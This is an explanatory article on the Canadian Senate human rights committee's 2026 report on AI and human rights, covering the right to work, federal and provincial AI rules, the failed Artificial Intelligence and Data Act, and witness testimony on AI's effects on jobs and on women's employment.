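# The Canadian Senate's Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights (December 2026)

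## The report, the committee and the rights at stake

The Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: Navigating the risks and opportunities of AI* in December 2026. The report is based on hearings about AI, economic security and work that the committee held between February and May of that year. The committee's central message is that Canadians will share the benefits of AI fairly only under a "human rights-based approach", and that without one the harms may outweigh the benefits. The senators called AI's net effect on jobs inconclusive. In the French edition, *L'intelligence artificielle et les droits de la personne*, they add that at this early stage nothing guarantees a gain for society as a whole.

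The document's file name indicates that it is the committee's sixth report of the parliamentary session that opened in May 2025. That fits the sequence, since the committee's *Third Report* (Senate of Canada, 2026) and *Fourth Report* (Senate of Canada, 2026), both about bills, are dated 2 June and 9 June.

### The committee and its order of reference

The Senate is the upper house of Canada's Parliament. The governor general appoints its 105 members on the prime minister's advice, and the elected House of Commons holds most of the political power. Senators do much of their detailed work in standing committees, small groups that each cover one field and last for a session of Parliament. The Senate of Canada's *Senate Committees FAQ* (2025) lists seventeen.

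The Senate of Canada's *Rules of the Senate* gives the human rights committee nine regular members, while most committees have twelve. The committee needs four of its members present to make a decision. Other senators may take part in meetings but not vote, except the government's representative and the leader of the opposition, who can vote on nearly every committee. Seven members attended the first hearing on AI, according to the Senate of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026): Dawn Arnold, Nancy Karetak-Lindell, Mary Jane McCallum, Marilou McPhedran, Mary Robinson, Paulette Senior and Kristopher Wells.

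Senior, a senator from Ontario, became chair unopposed at a meeting in June 2025, and Senator Wanda Thomas Bernard became deputy chair. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) records that Senior announced a plan at that meeting to alternate the chair every year with Senator Mary Coyle. Senator Denise Batters replied that any such change would need the committee's approval. Senior chaired the AI hearings and still signed as chair in June 2026. The position matters because the chair, on the committee's behalf, directs the research staff who prepare draft reports. For this study, the staff were two Library of Parliament analysts, Robert Mason, a lawyer, and Madalina Chesoi, a social policy generalist.

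A standing committee can study only matters that the Senate refers to it, through a motion called an order of reference. Senior gave notice of the AI motion on 4 December 2025, in the Senate of Canada's *Notice of Motion to Authorize Committee* (2025), and the Senate agreed to it on 5 February 2026 without a recorded vote. The order, in the Senate of Canada's *Committee Authorized to Study the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (2026), required the committee to examine how AI affects Canadians' human rights and economic security, with particular attention to vulnerable groups and to "the international human right to work". It set a deadline of 31 December 2026 and let the committee deposit its report with the Senate's clerk if the Senate was not sitting.

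The committee arguably had the authority to study AI already. The Senate of Canada's *Committee Authorized to Study Issues Relating to Human Rights Generally* (2025) had given it general permission to take up human rights questions until October 2029. The new order added a date and a starting point, which was how people earn a living. A study of AI and human rights could easily have started from police facial recognition or privacy instead.

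### The right to work

The phrase "international human right to work" points to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that has bound Canada since 1976. Article 6 defines the right to work as everyone's right to the opportunity to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept. Article 7 covers working conditions: fair wages and equal pay for work of equal value, safe and healthy workplaces, promotion based only on seniority and competence, and limits on working hours.

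Article 6 protects the "opportunity" to work. The UN committee that supervises the treaty explained in its General Comment No. 18 (2005) that this is not an unconditional right to get a job, so a company that replaces its bookkeepers with software does not, by that fact alone, put Canada in breach. The UN committee says the government has duties to respect, protect and fulfil the right. To respect it, the state must not itself deny people access to work, for example through a discriminatory hiring system in a federal department. To protect it, the state must restrain private employers. To fulfil it, the state must adopt policies that aim at full employment, and article 6 itself mentions vocational guidance and training.

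These duties don't all take effect at the same speed. Article 2 lets a state realize the treaty's rights progressively, within its available resources, which leaves a government a lot of room to argue about how much retraining it can afford. The ban on discrimination applies immediately. A claim about biased hiring software is therefore stronger than a claim that Ottawa has spent too little on displaced workers, even though the second problem might affect far more people.

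Canadian courts enforce only parts of the right to work. A treaty does not become domestic law in Canada until Parliament or a provincial legislature enacts it, and no statute enacts article 6 as a general right that a worker can sue to enforce. Judges do use treaties to interpret other law, but this helps only a person who already has another legal claim. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), a deportation case, the Supreme Court drew on the values of a children's rights treaty that Parliament had never enacted.

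The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individuals against governments, does not provide a general right to work either. It mentions a right to "pursue the gaining of a livelihood in any province", and in *Law Society of Upper Canada v. Skapinker* (1984) a South African citizen relied on those words to challenge a rule that kept non-citizens out of the Ontario bar. The Supreme Court held that the clause is about moving between provinces and creates no separate right to work. A later protocol to the Covenant lets individuals take a case to the UN committee, but Canada had not joined it as of 2025. That leaves periodic review, in which Canada reports to the committee and receives recommendations that no court will enforce.

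The enforceable part of the right to work is mostly protection against discrimination. An analyst whose employer lays her off because software now does her job may have claims to notice or severance under employment law, but she cannot ask a judge to find that Canada violated article 6. If the employer chose whom to lay off using a scoring tool that marked her down for absences caused by a disability, she can bring a discrimination complaint under the Canadian Human Rights Act or its provincial counterpart, depending on which government regulates her employer.

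### A human rights-based approach

The committee favours designing and judging policy by starting from the rights people hold and asking what governments and companies owe them. The vocabulary comes largely from the United Nations, whose agencies agreed in 2003 on a common account of this approach for development work. It distinguishes "rights-holders", who have claims, from "duty-bearers", who must answer them. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which are not themselves legally binding, extended the approach to companies, which should look for harm to people's rights in their own operations and repair the harm they cause.

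Suppose, for example, that a delivery company buys software to rank job applicants. A thousand people apply, a hundred of whom have a disability. The software picks 96 people without a disability and 4 with one for interviews. To the hiring manager, it has saved a week of reading and produced a strong shortlist. But applicants without a disability had a 10.7 per cent chance of an interview, while those with one had a 4 per cent chance. The software may penalize gaps in employment, which illness often causes.

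If the company only adds up costs and benefits, it can accept this result, since the savings are real and the loss falls on a few people. Under a human rights-based approach the saved hours do not cancel the applicants' claim to equal treatment. The company would have to:

- test the tool for such gaps before relying on it
- tell applicants that software ranked them, because people who don't know this can hardly complain about it
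- give someone on staff the power to overturn a ranking

The government, for its part, owes the applicants a law against discrimination and a body that can investigate.

The gap in the example is evidence but not proof. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty, and Canadian law lets an employer defend a requirement that the job really needs if accommodating the applicant would cause undue hardship. If the company's human recruiters used to interview only 2 of the 100 applicants with a disability, the software is an improvement but still looks unfair. The approach identifies who has a claim and who must answer it, but it doesn't set the threshold at which a gap becomes unacceptable or specify what a company should do when every available method falls short. Legislators and regulators have to settle those points, so the phrase alone commits a government to rather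 little.

### What a committee report can do

A Senate committee can send for people, papers and records and publish what it hears, but it cannot change the law, spend public money or order a minister to act. Its report contains the conclusions a majority of members agreed on, so a finding by "the committee" need not be unanimous. The Senate's rules give members of the audit and oversight committee a right to add dissenting opinions to its reports, but members of the human rights committee have no equivalent right.

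A report's main formal means of influence is the government response. Under rule 12-23, the Senate may request a "complete and detailed response" to a committee report, but only if senators have voted to adopt the report. Tabling it, or formally placing it before the chamber, is not enough. The request must appear in the report, in the motion to adopt it or in a separate motion afterwards. The government then has 150 calendar days to respond or explain why it hasn't. Had the Senate adopted a request on 15 December 2026, the deadline would have been 14 May 2027. If the government does neither by the deadline, the matter goes back to the committee.

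The government decides how much its response contains. The *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* (2023), which the Privy Council Office wrote for federal departments, allow ministers to answer each recommendation, group them by theme or send the chair a general letter. Cabinet must approve the text. Ministers do not typically use the accompanying Cabinet memorandum to seek authority for new policies or programs, so a favourable response is usually a statement of position, and any new program needs a separate decision.

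The Privy Council Office warns departments that a missed deadline could lead to a charge of contempt of Parliament. A Senate request survives an adjournment, but it lapses if the government ends the session (prorogation) or Parliament is dissolved for an election. A request from a House of Commons committee survives prorogation, and its 120-day period starts when the committee tables its report, without a vote of the whole chamber.

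The human rights committee has asked for such a response before. Canadian Lawyer's *Senate Committee tells Human Rights Commission to fix culture* describes an earlier report on anti-Black racism at the Canadian Human Rights Commission, the federal body that receives discrimination complaints. The senators had heard that the commission dismissed race-based complaints at a higher rate than others. They recommended a Black equity commissioner and modernized human rights and employment equity laws, and asked the government to respond. That history matters for AI too, because a worker in a federally regulated industry who suspects an algorithm is biased would complain to the same commission.

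### The hearings

The committee usually meets on Mondays from four o'clock. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) contains the transcripts of its AI study, including the opening hearing on 23 February and further hearings on 13, 20 and 27 April and 4 May.

| Date | Step in the study |
| --- | --- |
| 4 December 2025 | Senior gives notice of the motion |
| 5 February 2026 | The Senate adopts the order of reference |
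| 23 February | First hearing: three panels, eight witnesses |
| 13 April | Hearing, plus a closed session on future business |
| 20 April | Hearing |
| 27 April | Hearing, plus a closed session on future business |
| 4 May | Hearing, plus a closed session on a draft report and future business |
| December 2026 | The committee publishes its report |

The committee held its eleventh meeting of the session on 23 February and its fourteenth on 13 April. The two meetings in between quite possibly took place in March, but the numbering doesn't show whether they were about AI. The draft report of 4 May may not have been about AI either, since the official notice doesn't specify its subject and senators were still hearing evidence that day.

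The first hearing ranged more widely than the order of reference might suggest. Although the study was about livelihoods, about a third of the day went to people best known for worrying about losing control of AI. The first panel had two officials from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, and Emmanuel Zangio, a policy analyst who spoke for himself. The second had Samuel Buteau of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI; the computer scientist David Krueger of the Université de Montréal; and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The economist Joel Blit of the University of Waterloo and the political scientist Wendy Wong of the University of British Columbia followed.

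Zangio's statement related more directly to the right to work. He told the senators that AI tools had helped him, as a dyslexic student, to read and write. He also described a relative who had recently lost a job and would have missed urgently needed openings without guidance in using AI tools to format a résumé. These examples illustrate the "opportunity" in article 6, though two people's experience can't establish much about a labour market. A job may be formally open to everyone but still be out of reach for someone who has nobody to explain the software.

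Samir Chhabra, one of the two federal officials, had spoken just before him. Chhabra's first point about the law was that existing statutes still apply to AI, and that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination regardless of the technology involved.

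## Canadian rules on AI when the study began

Chhabra was right that existing laws apply to AI, but most of them are used only after someone has been harmed and complained. In February 2026, the binding federal rules written specifically for automated decisions covered federal departments and hardly anyone else.

According to the Senate of Canada transcript, Senator Dawn Arnold asked Chhabra whether some person or organization would ultimately look at outcomes and be responsible for preventing bad, unintended consequences. He compared how different countries regulate AI but did not name one.

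### Human rights and privacy law

The Canadian Human Rights Act of 1977 applies to the federal government and the industries it regulates, such as banks, airlines, railways and telephone companies. They may not refuse someone a job, or treat an employee worse, on grounds that include race, sex, age and disability. They also may not use a hiring practice that tends to deprive a class of people of opportunities on one of those grounds. This second rule suits software well because a complainant must show that a protected characteristic played a part in the result, but need not show that anyone intended it.

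A person normally has a year to complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which screens complaints and can send a case to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal. The tribunal can order an employer to drop a practice, pay lost wages and pay up to $20,000 for pain and suffering, with up to $20,000 more if the discrimination was wilful or reckless. But the Act doesn't require an employer to test a hiring tool before using it or to tell applicants that it exists, so someone who gets a standard rejection email has little reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved.

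The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), passed in 2000, is the main federal privacy law for business. It governs what companies do with personal information in commercial activity, but it covers employees' information only at federally regulated employers. Those employers can collect, without consent, the information they need to manage the employment relationship, provided they tell the employee. PIPEDA includes no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision.

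Enforcement is weak too. The Government of Canada acknowledged in its 2024 *Government Response to the Standing Committee on Human Resources* that the Privacy Commissioner acts as an ombudsperson and can issue only non-binding recommendations after an investigation. A complainant who wants an order must then go to the Federal Court. Chhabra told the senators that Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, intended to update PIPEDA, partly because of automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people.

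Even a much stronger privacy law would solve only part of the problem, because a company can collect résumés lawfully, store them securely and still use them to rank applicants unfairly.

### Who regulates employment

Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights". Since *Toronto Electric Commissioners v. Snider* (1925), courts have treated most labour relations as falling under that power. The federal government regulates its own workforce and certain industries, whose private employers have only about 6 per cent of Canada's employees.

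When the study began, the rules on AI in hiring depended on whether an employer was federally or provincially regulated. A Toronto bank using a résumé-screening program was subject to the Canadian Human Rights Act, PIPEDA and the Canada Labour Code, the federal employment statute. If a supermarket chain in the city used the same program, Ontario's Human Rights Code and employment standards applied instead. Since January 2026, Ontario's employment standards had required employers with 25 or more employees to disclose in public job postings that they used AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The bank had no such duty, so its applicants had less protection on this point than the supermarket's.

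Quebec went further by requiring businesses, since September 2023, to tell people when a decision about them is made exclusively by automated means, and to explain the reasons if asked. The word "exclusively" leaves a large loophole, because a company can avoid these duties by having an employee take a real part in the decision.

The federal government therefore can't simply legislate a national code for algorithms at work. It can set an example as an employer, set rules for federally regulated industries and pay for training. It can also try to regulate the software as a product that companies sell across provincial borders, as it did in 2022.

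### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The federal government had set a far more demanding rule for its own departments. Since 2020, they have had to follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal policy. It requires them to test data and models for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

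According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers about 97 institutions. It applies when software makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes cases where an official makes the final decision but software provides a score, summary or recommendation. For example, a department that uses AI to filter résumés for an interview list must comply. The Directive does not cover spam filters or programs that only apply an age limit copied from a regulation.

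Each department first fills in a questionnaire, described in the October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, on matters such as the effect on people's rights, whether the decision is reversible and where the data came from. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover safeguards. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into, and the 2023 text of the Directive sets stricter duties for the higher levels.

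| Level | Score | Must a human make the final decision? | Approval needed to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | No | None specified |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | No | None specified |
| III, high | 51–75% | Yes | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Yes | Treasury Board |

A department may take 15 per cent off a tool's risk score if it scores at least 60 of the 75 points for safeguards. For example, a screening tool that scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, is at Level III. The reduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which puts it at Level II, where it may make decisions without direct human involvement.

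The discount is reasonable in principle, since safeguards reduce risk. But the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and a few points could mean that a person is rejected without a human making the decision. The instructions also tell staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it. Departments must post the final assessment online, which provides some check on this.

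In June 2023 the federal employment department used a machine learning model to close about 45,000 recalculations of unemployment benefits without an agent reviewing them, according to the Government of Canada's 2024 response. The department was highly confident that these recalculations would not change what the claimants received.

The Directive has significant exclusions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency because of the statute that created the agency. By 2024, the agency had investigated, and in some cases deployed, more than 300 AI projects. The Directive also does not cover the military, national security systems or agents of Parliament such as the Privacy Commissioner. Systems that predate April 2020 are exempt unless a department has significantly modified them. Some departments were still bringing systems into compliance when the hearings began. The Button Newsletter gives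 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for certain existing systems.

The government enforces the Directive internally. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, can impose consequences on departments that don't comply. Someone the system turns down can use any existing appeal process and ask the Federal Court to review an unfair decision, but the Directive creates no tribunal and no right to compensation. It is still the best federal rule on this list, because it requires departments to look for bias before a system harms anyone.

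### A voluntary code, a research institute and a treaty

The nearest equivalent for private companies was the Voluntary Code of Conduct on advanced generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), which the federal government launched in September 2023. Companies that sign it commit to assessing and curating their training data, addressing potential biases early and testing their systems in varied ways. Chhabra told the senators that 46 companies had signed, from small start-ups to large global firms.

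Companies don't have to sign the code, no one inspects whether signatories follow it, and there are no penalties for breaking it. It also doesn't address many workplace complaints, because it covers only generative AI. A signatory could sort job applicants with an ordinary statistical program, and the code's commitments wouldn't apply. The government had presented the code as a "critical bridge" until a statute came into force, but none ever did.

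The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a research body with $50 million in funding over five years from 2024. Chhabra's examples of relevant research included work on safer and fairer models for linguistic minorities. They also included a National Research Council study of how safeguards can accidentally disappear when developers fine-tune a system (train it further for a particular use). A regulator might eventually use work like this to decide what to test for. The institute can't order a company to hand over a hiring tool, and it doesn't handle complaints.

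Chhabra also cited the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. He correctly called it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it did not yet bind Canada. Canada signed on 11 February 2025, and a signature mostly commits a state not to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Treaty records showed no Canadian ratification as of mid-June 2026, although the European Union had ratified a month earlier. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2025).

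Ratifying the Council of Europe treaty would leave Ottawa much choice in how it deals with private companies' AI. Article 3 obliges each party to address the risks this AI creates, either by applying the treaty's rules to the companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ottawa might present a voluntary code as one such measure.

The constitution also limits Ottawa's power to carry out the Council of Europe's AI convention. In 1937 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck down federal statutes on wages, rest days and working hours that Parliament had passed to carry out labour treaties. It held that Ottawa gains no power over provincial matters by signing a treaty about them. Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks* reported that the federal government consulted provinces and territories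 before signing. To apply the convention to most workplaces, Ottawa would need the provinces to legislate too.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Ottawa had tried to write a general law for private companies. In June 2022 it introduced Bill C-27, which would have replaced PIPEDA, created a privacy tribunal and enacted the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have regulated companies that design, supply or run "high-impact" AI systems in interprovincial or international trade. It could have applied to the Toronto supermarket because Ottawa would have been regulating a traded product and leaving the employment contract to Ontario, though a province might well have challenged that in court.

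The bill originally left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023 the government proposed an initial list, which included systems for recruitment, hiring, promotion and firing. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risk of biased output before putting such a system on the market, and keep monitoring it in use. An output counted as biased if it treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act. Fines could have reached $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater, with heavier penalties for knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm.

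The delivery company's software gave applicants with a disability a much lower chance of an interview. Under AIDA, the vendor would have had to look for that kind of gap before selling the tool, and the delivery company would have had to watch for it afterwards, even if no applicant suspected anything. The privacy part of the bill would have let applicants ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affected them, and would have let the Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders.

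Civil society groups complained that the government had drafted AIDA with little public consultation and left too much to regulations that Parliament would never vote on. Legal scholars, including Teresa Scassa of the University of Ottawa, objected that the industry minister would promote the AI industry while also regulating it through a commissioner in the minister's department. The bill exempted federal institutions. It also defined harm as harm to an individual, a definition that suits the case of a rejected applicant better than harm to a neighbourhood or an occupation.

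At hearings for the House of Commons of Canada's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the Canadian Labour Force* (2024), Nathalie Blais of the Canadian Union of Public Employees in Quebec called for guidelines in the bill to protect workers' rights. Other witnesses were concerned about the effects on businesses. Two wanted Canadian rules to align with those of the European Union or countries such as the United States, and Anthony Durocher of the Competition Bureau warned that small firms have far fewer resources for compliance.

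The government argued that AI changes too quickly for a detailed statute, and that regulations, with consultation on each, could keep up. It also argued that AIDA would be Canada's first law designed to address systemic bias in AI. The 2023 amendments addressed much of the complaint about vagueness and spelled out more of the commissioner's role, but they didn't make the commissioner independent. This lack of independence was probably the most serious objection, because a regulator inside the industry department would have had to fine companies that its own minister was courting. The government could defend the exemption for federal institutions by pointing to the Directive, though the Directive had exclusions of its own.

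Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and the governor general prorogued Parliament on his advice. Prorogation ends government bills that haven't passed. C-27 had been before Parliament for two and a half years and was still with the House industry committee, which had started with the privacy clauses and not yet reached AIDA.

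AIDA died when it did by political accident, but the government chose not to revive it. Chhabra told the senators that regulators can find it difficult to govern such a broad technology "from a central standpoint". Under Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, the government was encouraging existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields and then looking for gaps, an approach Chhabra called "a bit of a hybrid".

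### The House committee's 2024 recommendations

The House of Commons human resources committee had already studied AI and work. It held five meetings and heard 21 witnesses in November 2023, then made eight recommendations in May 2024. The Conservatives attached a dissenting opinion.

Its witnesses disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Marguerita Lane, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, thought current legislation might be sufficient to protect workers. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said, in effect, that Canada had designed its laws before AI existed and should update them. Danick Soucy of the Canadian Union of Public Employees in Quebec wanted protections in place before companies adopted AI widely, including a requirement that employers declare its use and consult workers. The economist David Autor called AI systems "opaque",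 so it may be unclear how a decision about someone's work was made, which is a reason to side with Hadfield and Soucy.

The government supported two recommendations outright and six "in principle", a phrase that left it a lot of room.

| Recommendation | Government's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Review federal labour law for its capacity to protect workers | Supported, with no date for the review |
| Develop a framework for ethical AI at work with provinces and labour | In principle, but not among its planned initiatives |
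| Invest in skills training | In principle, citing existing programs and budget money |
| Review workers' privacy and create enforceable rules | In principle, pointing to Bill C-27 |
| Fund AI adoption by small businesses and nonprofits | In principle, pointing to existing programs |
| Use AI to make government more efficient | Supported, with a long list of projects |
| Include labour and civil society on the AI advisory council, and report back within a year | In principle, with no promise to report back |
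| Track AI's effects on the labour market | In principle, with existing surveys |

The longest and most concrete answer was about the government's own efficiency. The $50 million over four years for training had already been in the April 2024 budget, before the committee reported. Chhabra cited the same $50 million to the senators in 2026. When Senator Kristopher Wells asked how much of it was for young people, Chhabra had no figure and offered to ask the employment department. He did not mention a completed review of labour law or a national workplace framework. The answer on privacy had depended on Bill C-27, so it lapsed when the bill died.

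The government reasonably argued that labour market research can't usually prove that AI caused a change in employment, though it can track correlations over time. The senators ran into the same difficulty when they asked about jobs.

### What no federal rule covered

Chhabra's approach works best where a regulator already oversees products before they reach the public. Health Canada can examine AI in a medical device before a hospital buys it. The Competition Bureau can look at companies that set prices by algorithm. Hiring software has no such regulator, because the Canadian Human Rights Commission doesn't license it and the federal labour department has authority over only a small share of employers.

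Private companies could therefore do all of the following in February 2026 without meeting a federal rule specific to AI:

- rank or reject job applicants
- recommend whom to promote or dismiss
- assign shifts and tasks, or score workers' performance
- offer the public a general-purpose chatbot

General laws still applied to each of these, as did some provincial rules. The federal bank supervisor had published a guideline on managing the risks of statistical and AI models, due to take effect in May 2027. This was closer to a dedicated rule, but its main purpose is to keep banks sound, and a sound bank can still use software that turns away qualified applicants. Chhabra said the government was considering how to address chatbots through legislation on online harms.

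Responsibility was also divided. The senators took "economic security" to mean people's ability to earn a living. Katherine Burke, the other industry department official on the panel, said her department uses the phrase to mean the country's ability to withstand outside threats to its sovereignty. Neither official was responsible for labour law.

A federally regulated employer could therefore buy a hiring tool and use it to reject a thousand people without testing it. The human rights and privacy commissions could open a case on their own initiative, but the employer did not have to tell them that the tool existed.

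## The hearings on jobs and young workers

Witnesses disagreed about whether AI was reducing the number of entry-level jobs. Martin Kwan, a legal scholar affiliated with the University of North Carolina, told the senators on 20 April that these jobs were vanishing and that many of the losses would be permanent. A week earlier, Mahtab Laghaei had told them that AI had "not yet reduced the availability of junior roles".

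Laghaei is a policy analyst at The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University. According to the Senate of Canada transcript of 13 April, she attributed the claim to a *Globe and Mail* article by her colleague Viet Vu, an economic researcher, but didn't name the data behind it. The Dais had recently published studies of generative AI in the public, financial and creative sectors, using Canadian job postings. She said they estimated how likely AI is to automate the tasks in a job. Such estimates can't show that employers are still hiring juniors.

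Kwan cited no study either. He pointed to high youth unemployment and to companies that had already replaced people to save money. Other witnesses made a better case for each side.

### The case for alarm

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University, explained how junior jobs could disappear without layoffs. Employers pay for bundles of tasks, he says in the Senate of Canada transcript of 20 April, and they will regroup those tasks because AI can now draft, code and summarize cheaply. Junior analysts and entry-level developers do many of the routine tasks because that is how they learn the profession, so the profession may survive but become harder to enter. Daley expected the first sign to be "the job that is never posted" and warned that the damage might be done before it was obvious in national statistics.

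This is the strongest argument for Kwan's position, though it is hard to test because, if it is right, ordinary employment figures will still look fine for a while. Firms have a reason to keep hiring juniors, since they will eventually run out of seniors if they stop. But self-interest won't necessarily fix the problem, because each firm can hope to poach people its competitors have trained.

Shelby Austin, who runs the software company Arteria AI, made the most alarming forecast. She expected an economic and financial crisis, with heavy unemployment, within 24 to 36 months. Her staff wrote 30 to 50 per cent of the company's code before the winter holidays, but less than 10 per cent of the first drafts by April. This is first-hand evidence of how fast a programmer's tasks can change. She also cited 14,000 job cuts at Amazon and 30,000 at Oracle, which are weaker evidence because large technology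 companies also cut staff to undo over-hiring or pay for data centres.

Austin said that Goldman Sachs predicted that 300 million jobs would "dissipate", and she thought the figure conservative. In 2023, the bank estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that the jobs will disappear.

Sarah Ryan, the acting research director of the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), said hospitals had already eliminated many medical transcription jobs, and television stations had eliminated many closed-captioning jobs. Some of the union's collective agreements keep workers on the payroll after software takes over their work, but the job still disappears for the next person who would have held it, much as Daley described. But Ryan was sceptical of technology executives' predictions that half of white-collar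 jobs would disappear, and called such talk partly "a sales tactic".

The economist Evelyn Forget of the University of Manitoba thought total employment would very probably rise, but she also expected large-scale structural unemployment, in which people are out of work while employers can't find the skills they need. She said firms were already shedding experienced mid-career workers as well as entry-level jobs, because they found it easier to hire people with digital skills than to retrain a 50-year-old. If she is right, a policy aimed only at young people would miss many of the workers AI displaces.

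### The case for calm

Rosalie Wyonch of the C.D. Howe Institute, an economic policy think tank, relied on what Canadian businesses had told Statistics Canada. About 12 per cent were using AI, and more than two-thirds either had no plans to adopt it or were unsure. Among businesses that had used it, 89.4 per cent reported no related change in employment, and 70 per cent of those planning to adopt it expected no change. Only 2.3 per cent of businesses planned to start using AI that year, so she thought adoption might be slowing.

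Vu, who appeared alongside Laghaei, drew on the same survey to argue that AI was spreading at about the pace of earlier technologies. He said gradual change gives workers time to move and existing programs time to help them. Laghaei gave the example of a junior personal finance adviser who used to work out product recommendations for clients. Software now generates them, and the adviser's value lies in judging them and dealing with the client. The example is plausible, but it doesn't show how many junior advisers a firm will want once each can serve more clients.

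In the Senate of Canada transcript of 27 April, Mohamad Yaghi of Farm Credit Canada, a federally owned lender, says that a shortage of more than 28,000 workers in 2022 contributed to $3.5 billion in agricultural losses. He says AI is filling in for agronomists and government farm advisers whose jobs disappeared years ago. He also cites a 2024 Statistics Canada finding that only 6 per cent of businesses adopting AI had cut employment because of it. Yaghi runs Farm Credit Canada's software division, so he has an interest in the technology, but AI can hardly have displaced advisers whose jobs were already gone.

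David Lie, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, objected to the assumption that companies would use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people. He called it short-sighted and asked what the same number of workers could achieve with better tools. This is good advice for managers with a backlog, but those whose customers don't want more of the product have less reason to take it.

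Senator Kristopher Wells thought Ryan's and Wyonch's statistics were "very divergent" and asked both for their sources. Ryan replied that in some ways they were saying similar things. Her figures, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, covered jobs that AI could automate, while Wyonch's covered what businesses reported after adopting it. Both sets of figures can be true, and much of the confusion at the hearings came from using one kind to rebut the other.

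### How researchers measure exposure

Ryan told the committee that occupations dominated by women were twice as likely to be "exposed" to generative AI, which is a narrower claim than saying they were "affected". Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change an occupation's tasks.

The ILO's 2025 global index, by Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and colleagues, starts with nearly 30,000 task descriptions from Poland's official classification of occupations. The researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, and had a smaller group of experts review the answers. They then used an AI model to score the remaining tasks. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

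Suppose the tasks of an administrative assistant score as follows:

| Task | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Entering data | 0.9 |
| Drafting letters | 0.8 |
| Scheduling meetings | 0.7 |
| Ordering supplies | 0.5 |
| Greeting visitors | 0.1 |

The average exposure score for administrative assistants is 0.6. To get a national share, the researcher chooses a cut-off and counts the people in every occupation above it. For example, a country of 1,000 workers might have 150 administrative assistants at 0.6, 250 accountants at 0.5 and 600 people in other occupations at 0.2. With the same jobs and technology, 40 per cent of workers would be highly exposed at a cut-off of 0.45, but only 15 per cent at 0.55.

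The ILO also looks at how much the scores vary within an occupation. In its highest category, nearly all of an occupation's tasks score high, which leaves the worker few other tasks. The assistant in this example might fall outside that category because the job includes greeting visitors.

Statistics Canada's main estimate, by Tahsin Mehdi and René Morissette (2024), is based on abilities instead of tasks. It uses an American index that links ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, then weights each ability by its importance in an occupation. A second measure, complementarity, covers features of a job that favour keeping a person in charge, such as how serious a mistake would be, so surgeons score high and clerks score low.

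Mehdi and Morissette estimated that in May 2021:

- 31 per cent of employees had highly exposed jobs with low complementarity, where displacement is the greater worry
- 29 per cent had highly exposed jobs with high complementarity, where augmentation is more likely
- 40 per cent had less exposed jobs

The study counts an occupation as highly exposed to AI if it scores above the median occupation, so roughly half of all occupations will always qualify, however capable AI is. The estimate is useful for ranking Canadian jobs by exposure, but it doesn't measure how many of them AI can do. The first two figures add up to 60 per cent, but this doesn't mean that AI threatens 60 per cent of Canadian jobs.

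### Women's jobs

Ryan said that 16 per cent of women-dominated jobs were at high risk of automation, compared with 3 per cent of male-dominated ones. Daley, who also cited the ILO, gave figures of 9.6 per cent of women's employment and 3.5 per cent of men's in high-income countries. The two sets of figures are compatible because Ryan compared jobs held mostly by women with jobs held mostly by men, which leaves out mixed occupations, while Daley compared all employed women with all employed men.

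Daley's version is easier to apply to a whole country. In a typical high-income economy, about 96 of every 1,000 employed women work in the most exposed occupations, compared with about 35 of every 1,000 employed men. The gap is large because women hold most clerical and administrative jobs, but most employed women still work in less exposed occupations.

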